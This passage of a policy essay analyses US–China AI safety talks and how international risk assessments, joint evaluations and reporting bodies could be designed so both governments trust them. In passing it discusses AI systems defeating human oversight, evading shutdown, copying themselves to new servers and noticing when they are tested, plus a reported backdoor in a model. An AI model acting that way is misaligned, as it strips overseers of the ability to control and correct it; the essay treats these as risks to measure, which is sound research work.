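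Chinese think tanks are more explicit. In its 13 May essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems, among others. Scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan also listed loss of control among the subjects for official talks. None of these statements is government policy.

There is less evidence on the American side, and some of it suggests the opposite. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

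If these public positions reflect private beliefs, China may be above the 6.7% threshold and the United States below it, in which case both would race. But the positions may not reflect private beliefs, because China has less to lose from talk of caution while it is behind, and Trump has political reasons to sound confident.

Cooperation on misuse could still help indirectly by building trust. A government that puts the risk of losing control at 10% needs to be 69% confident that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. If a year of useful warnings about cyberattacks raised its confidence from 60% to 70%, it would become willing to hold back. The same warnings would make no difference to a government that put the risk at 3%, because it would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

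### What continued competition reveals

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Xiao had urged both governments in September to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models. China called the accusation groundless.

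China has acted on its suspicions too. Its national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned internal use of the model. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media attributed the American request for AI talks to fear of losing the race.

One or both governments may still take the danger seriously. A state that fears loss of control but distrusts its rival has good reason to deny it chips. Washington's chip controls are strong evidence that it wants to stay ahead, but a government could impose them whether it thinks AI is safe or thinks only its own laboratories can be trusted with it.

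Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen are closer to the latter view. He called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument in September. He called for a slowdown to improve safety but also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". People who see the rival's AI as the main threat may become more eager to race as their fear grows. In the earlier example, a state that became more afraid only of its rival's system needed more trust before it would hold back.

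Two governments could therefore both grow more worried about AI without coming closer to restraint. Shared concern helps only if each government believes that its own system might escape control.

### Did the assessments make any difference?

At least some Chinese policy experts have used the *International AI Safety Report*. The CICIR essay cited it on the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. In September, Xiao proposed structuring the official dialogue around the report's three categories: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as effects on employment.

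She thought misuse offered the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Systemic risks, a category in which she included child protection, might be the least politically sensitive. For malfunctions, the category closest to loss of control, she suggested a joint technical working group and common approaches to evaluation, incident reporting and model releases. She did not propose that either country slow down.

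Xiao's essay is good evidence that the report can supply a vocabulary, but weak evidence that it changed anyone's beliefs, since a writer can borrow its headings without revising her estimate of the danger. Xiao has also taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks from the start, so she would probably know the report even if no official had read it.

The renewed talks may instead be a response to new AI systems and incidents. The CICIR authors cited Anthropic's Mythos model as their example of rapidly advancing AI. Xiao based her case for better communication on the Hugging Face breach, in which, she noted, an open-source Chinese model helped contain OpenAI's agents. Officials could have learned about both from the news without reading an international assessment.

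Events also explain the timing better than reports do. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" a few weeks after the first Safety Report came out, and the United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026. It agreed to talks in May, when Mythos was already worrying Chinese analysts, and proposed the alert system about two months after the breach. A system for reporting incidents is a more natural response to an incident than to a review of the scientific literature.

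Summit politics may also explain part of the change. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and needed agreements to announce. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the September summit as producing no major breakthroughs. A dialogue with no agreed agenda was easy to offer in those circumstances. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the alert system required only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. This helps explain why the governments could agree to it while accusing each other of theft and malice.

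The assessments may still have had some influence. The UN panel published its preliminary report in July, close to the Hugging Face breach, so their effects can't be separated by timing. The assessments may also have affected whether officials took the breach as a warning about AI in general or blamed one careless company. Most likely, new models and incidents put AI on the agenda, and the assessments provided terms that some of the people preparing the talks could use to discuss it.

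To find out whether an assessment changed a government's beliefs, researchers would need to know what officials thought before and after reading it, and what they would have thought without it. Neither government has published a probability of catastrophe, and the evidence from China is mostly short official statements and essays by experts outside government. Officials may be more frightened than their public statements suggest, or much less. Documents published in 2024 showed what scientists at an American weapons laboratory had concluded about nuclear winter in 1983.

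## What would make an assessment believable to both sides?

Some of Washington's and Beijing's objections to AI assessments are more about who runs them and how others might use them than about their findings. Better design could address some of these. But a change that makes a report more convincing to one government often makes it slower to produce, or vaguer, or less convincing to the other government.

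### Who writes it

Independent experts write both existing AI reports, so a suspicious government can dismiss the reports as the work of people it didn't choose. A report by government nominees would be harder to dismiss, and the nominees would know what officials at home need to learn. But they would also find it harder to report anything embarrassing to their governments.

The people who best know the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) advised the UN to keep current employees of companies and governments off the panel's main committee, but to allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. This would limit companies' influence, but outsiders would have to write the central text.

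Matched national teams could be another way to deal with distrust. American and Chinese scientists would agree on a list of questions and definitions, answer them separately, publish on the same day, and then meet to explain their differences. Each government would hear about the danger from scientists it had chosen, much as President Bush heard about climate change from the US National Academy of Sciences in 2001.

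Two separate reports can be more convincing than one joint report if the teams work from different evidence. Each government would also see what the other's chosen scientists were willing to say in public.

The teams might defend their governments' positions, as American and Soviet seismologists seemed to do in 1959. If both teams published their data and calculations, each could rerun the other's work. Readers could also give extra weight to findings that hurt the interests of the team reporting them, such as an American report that an American model had evaded shutdown.

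In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose something similar for the official talks. Each government would explain how it tests for and reduces a short list of risks, but neither would adopt a safeguard in return for a concession. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Governments that distrust each other could accept such an exchange fairly easily. However, it expressly rules out holding back only because the other side does, which is the main reason to hold back in an assurance game. The exchange might bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer, but they would need something else to build trust.

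### Who approves it

Scientists can work quickly and write bluntly when they control their own text, but governments have more reason to stand by a text they helped write. After a workshop held by Carnegie and Oxford in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could offer both advantages. They proposed that the UN produce a broad report with member states closely involved, and that independent academics write a narrower one about advanced AI.

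| | Proposed UN track | UN panel today | Proposed independent track | Safety Report today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Many risks and benefits | Many risks and benefits, civilian only | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of the most capable AI |
| Control of the text | Scientists and governments | Scientists | Scientists | Scientists |
| Timing | A cycle of several years | Yearly, plus briefs | At least yearly | Yearly, plus updates |
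| Role of governments | Help write and approve | Appoint the members | Limited, such as endorsing the questions | Nominate reviewers |

Only the independent track exists in roughly the proposed form, and it still lacks a permanent international host. The UN panel is closer to the scientist-led UN body that Pouget and colleagues advised against. They feared such a body might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings.

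The panel has not diluted its warnings about loss of control. The concern about legitimacy has proved better founded, because no government has had to accept or contest a single sentence. Pouget and colleagues also advised the UN not to use the independent report as its only source on advanced AI. The panel already relies on that report for several central points.

Morse and colleagues proposed a way to involve governments without the deadlock that consensus has caused at the IPCC. The UN General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, and experts would draft a report each year. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording, or to approve the report if it could not reach consensus.

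A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27 votes, so one objector could not block the report, but 14 could. The footnotes might be the most useful part for rivals. When the United States voted against the UN panel, China could not tell whether it was rejecting the science or the institution. A footnote objecting to a passage on loss of control would be much more specific. The absence of a footnote would be weaker evidence of what a government believes, since governments often don't object to statements they don't intend to act on.

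Under the voting rule, twenty-seven other states could rewrite a passage on the US–China race against the wishes of both countries. The report would then lack the two endorsements that matter most for restraint between them. The General Assembly instead chose a panel of 40 individual experts, with no council of states to approve their work.

### What it asks

Experts could also form a consensus without governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* argues that the Safety Report gathers evidence well, but that AI researchers have no established process to help them settle their disagreements. It proposes that the NeurIPS conference try a year-round working group, a special category for papers that try to build consensus, and debates with surveys before and after the conference.

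More than 16,000 people attended the 2024 conference. A survey that sampled them well could show how common a view is among AI researchers, which a statement by hand-picked signatories can't. Repeating the survey after the discussion could show whether people had changed their minds, and reporting the answers by country would make it more useful to the US and Chinese governments. But visa problems keep some researchers away, and the conference depends heavily on industry funding. Consensus processes can also neglect extreme outcomes, because experts find it easier to agree on the expected case.

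The proposal gives narrow examples of what experts might agree on, such as which tests are valid or how to decide which models a rule should cover. Experts currently disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good enough guide to its danger.

A panel could likewise break the question of catastrophe into smaller ones. Engineers have done this for nuclear reactors since a 1975 American study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recounts that the study split a major accident into a series of events and estimated the probability of each. Suppose governments A and B apply this method to the Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control, estimating the probability of each on the assumption that the conditions above it hold.

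| If both states race | A's estimate | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to defeat human oversight | 80% | 80% |
| It tends to use that ability harmfully | 50% | 15% |
| People deploy it where it can cause a catastrophe | 25% | 25% |
| All three | 10% | 3% |

A and B now know that they disagree only about AI's tendencies, so they can look for a test that would provide evidence about those tendencies. Before running it, each would state how far each possible result would change its estimate. If B considered an alarming result three times as likely when the harmful tendency exists as when it doesn't, that result would raise B's second figure from 15% to 35%. B's overall estimate would then reach 6.9%, just above the 6.7% threshold.

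A would also have to accept the possibility of a reassuring result. One of the same strength would cut its second figure from 50% to 25% and its overall estimate to 5%, and A would then prefer to race. Supporters of restraint may not like that, but a panel is harder to dismiss as alarmist if it says in advance what would make it less worried.

A chain like this can give false confidence, because it works best when experts can list the ways a system might fail, and general-purpose AI may fail in ways that nobody has listed. Bayesian networks are more flexible. They map how each event affects the others and update the estimates as evidence arrives, but experts still find it hard to supply well-calibrated figures. A single test may also resolve little of the disagreement, as the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried experts found.

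### What each side can check

A government that can repeat a test itself doesn't have to trust whoever reported the result. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU already practise this through a network formed in November 2024, which includes the United States but not China. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guide to good testing practice in July 2026.

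*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint exercise. In the cybersecurity part, Britain, the EU and Australia ran the same two sets of hacking tests, one with 40 difficult tasks and one with 79 easier ones, on the same two openly available models. The institutes began with common settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then changed them one at a time.

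The choice of task set affected success most. Changing the instructions had no significant effect. Making the models' output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's, possibly because the models had different limits on how varied their output could be. Two governments that used different settings could therefore disagree about a model without either being dishonest.

The two sides could also disagree by chance. On 57% of the easier tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. For the other model, it was 49%. Suppose a model succeeds in copying itself to a new server in 10% of attempts. If each side tries ten times, there is a 45% chance that only one sees it happen. With 50 attempts each, the chance is about 1%. In the exercise, uncertainty about overall success rates levelled off after five attempts, but detecting rare and dangerous behaviour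 would take many more.

The tests would also have to work in English and Chinese. The network's second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to check whether models' safeguards held across languages. The third exercise included Mandarin in its tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

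Washington and Beijing could build on this work in stages. Both would first run an agreed test on the same open model until their results matched. Each would then run it on its own unreleased models and publish the results in enough detail for outsiders to understand and trust them, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends. A government could still cheat by testing a weaker model and claiming it was its best.

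The existing network may not suit China. Neither China nor the United States is listed as a participant in the third exercise, although the institutes used test software from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the centre will keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. China could reasonably prefer to agree on test methods elsewhere.

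### What secrecy rules out

Neither government will let its rival examine everything. Chinese researchers have argued that they need access to AI systems to assess their safety, but officials in Washington can easily see this as pressure to share American technology, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model, which had found previously unknown software flaws.

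A realistic test of whether AI can attack a power grid could show a rival how to do it, or give the rival tasks on which to train its own models. An American executive order of June 2026 therefore set up a classified test of hacking ability, which developers can choose to take before releasing a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House had finalised the framework by early August. The White House later declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the test's threshold remains secret, Beijing can't adopt the same one or check whether Washington respects it.

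Governments can sometimes share a safeguard without sharing the secrets behind it. Since April 2024, American nuclear agencies have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting and helped the company build filters for dangerous nuclear questions. Other developers are now learning the method. Asia Society considers biological, radiological and nuclear misuse a more promising subject than hacking for early exchanges with China, partly because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure.

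Loss of control may be easier to discuss than hacking, but it doesn't avoid the problem entirely. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October where Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to test models that notice they are being tested and how to build secure environments to contain them. These methods reveal little about weapons, but they could help a rival build more reliable agents and so speed up the race a little. Kyle Chan of Brookings preferred to start with "selective sharing", in which the governments would discuss limited or already public information about incidents.

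Washington's other reasons for talking could give Chinese officials good reason to disclose less. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for what they might reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

### Where it happens, and how often

Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the independent report: the network of national institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies. They described their 2024 ratings as initial.

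| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network has more experience now, but China remains outside it. China is also only a partner of the OECD, not a member. The Science Council avoids some of this difficulty because governments don't run it, but it depends on funding for individual projects and may have less influence over companies.

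A third country could host the meetings, whichever body ran the report. Singapore has hosted talks on AI research priorities that included Chinese and American scientists, but it belongs to the network. A neutral location would make it easier for both sides to attend, though it would matter less than who chose the authors and who handled their data.

Timing matters as much as location. If the length of tasks that AI agents can manage keeps doubling at the rate Bengio and colleagues reported, it would more than triple between yearly reports but less than double between half-yearly ones. Morse and colleagues suggested that working groups publish a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. But publishing faster leaves less time for review, and a hurried mistake would give sceptics a reason to doubt the next report.

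Scientists could publish new results every few months, while governments could approve the assessment's definitions and test methods less often. Setting dates in advance for revising the methods could help avoid a dispute like the one over the Nevada data in 1959.

### Who receives it

Someone in government still has to be able to understand a convincing report and act on it, and neither country has a single body that clearly fills that role. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test advanced models have little power and the officials with power lack that knowledge.

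In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing advanced models but can't stop a company from releasing one. The White House forced out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days after he started. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence, but its strengths are in intelligence and cybersecurity. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but it has a small staff for the job and has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy.

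China has a similar gap. Its internet regulator approves AI services, its planning commission helps direct investment, and its foreign ministry represents the country abroad, but none of them specialises in evaluating extreme risks from AI. China's AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes that know more about those risks. It has no regulatory power and doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do.

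A warning could reach the presidents without changing what either government does. Asia Society argues that leaders' support without capable agencies produces "a channel rather than a process". MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation include senior officials and technical experts. This would help during the talks but would not determine who acts afterwards.

Each government could name one office to receive assessments, check the technical claims and publish a reply by a fixed date. The reply would state which findings the government accepted, which it disputed and what it planned to do. The rival government could learn more from this reply than from a signature or a speech. Officials might keep the reply vague to avoid committing themselves, and other agencies would probably resist giving one office so much influence. An American administration could also abolish the office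 its predecessor had created.

Asia Society expects that even a loose arrangement of technical exchanges and political oversight between the two countries would take at least one to two years to set up.

### Participation, speed or sharp conclusions

The best design depends on what an assessment is for. The case for wide participation is that an AI catastrophe would harm every country, and more than two countries may eventually be able to cause one. A report with authors from every region is also harder to dismiss as an American or Chinese project. But many governments care more about access to AI than about loss of control, so a report written for all of them has to cover far more than the AI race.

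Speed matters most when the evidence changes quickly. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach within months, while officials were still discussing what to do about such incidents. A document that needed approval from dozens of governments would probably have arrived too late to influence that discussion, although governments would have had more reason to stand by it.

The case for sharp conclusions is strongest when the aim is mutual restraint between two states, because a statement that experts disagree won't persuade a sceptical government. But a precise probability can also spread a mistake. Publishing the reasoning behind it, and the observations that would change it, reduces that risk somewhat.

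Matched American and Chinese teams could start by testing one narrow question, such as whether today's best models can evade shutdown. They would not need agreement from other UN members, and they could repeat the test whenever a new model appeared. Other countries would have no say in the result, though they would share the consequences if the two governments drew the wrong conclusion from it.
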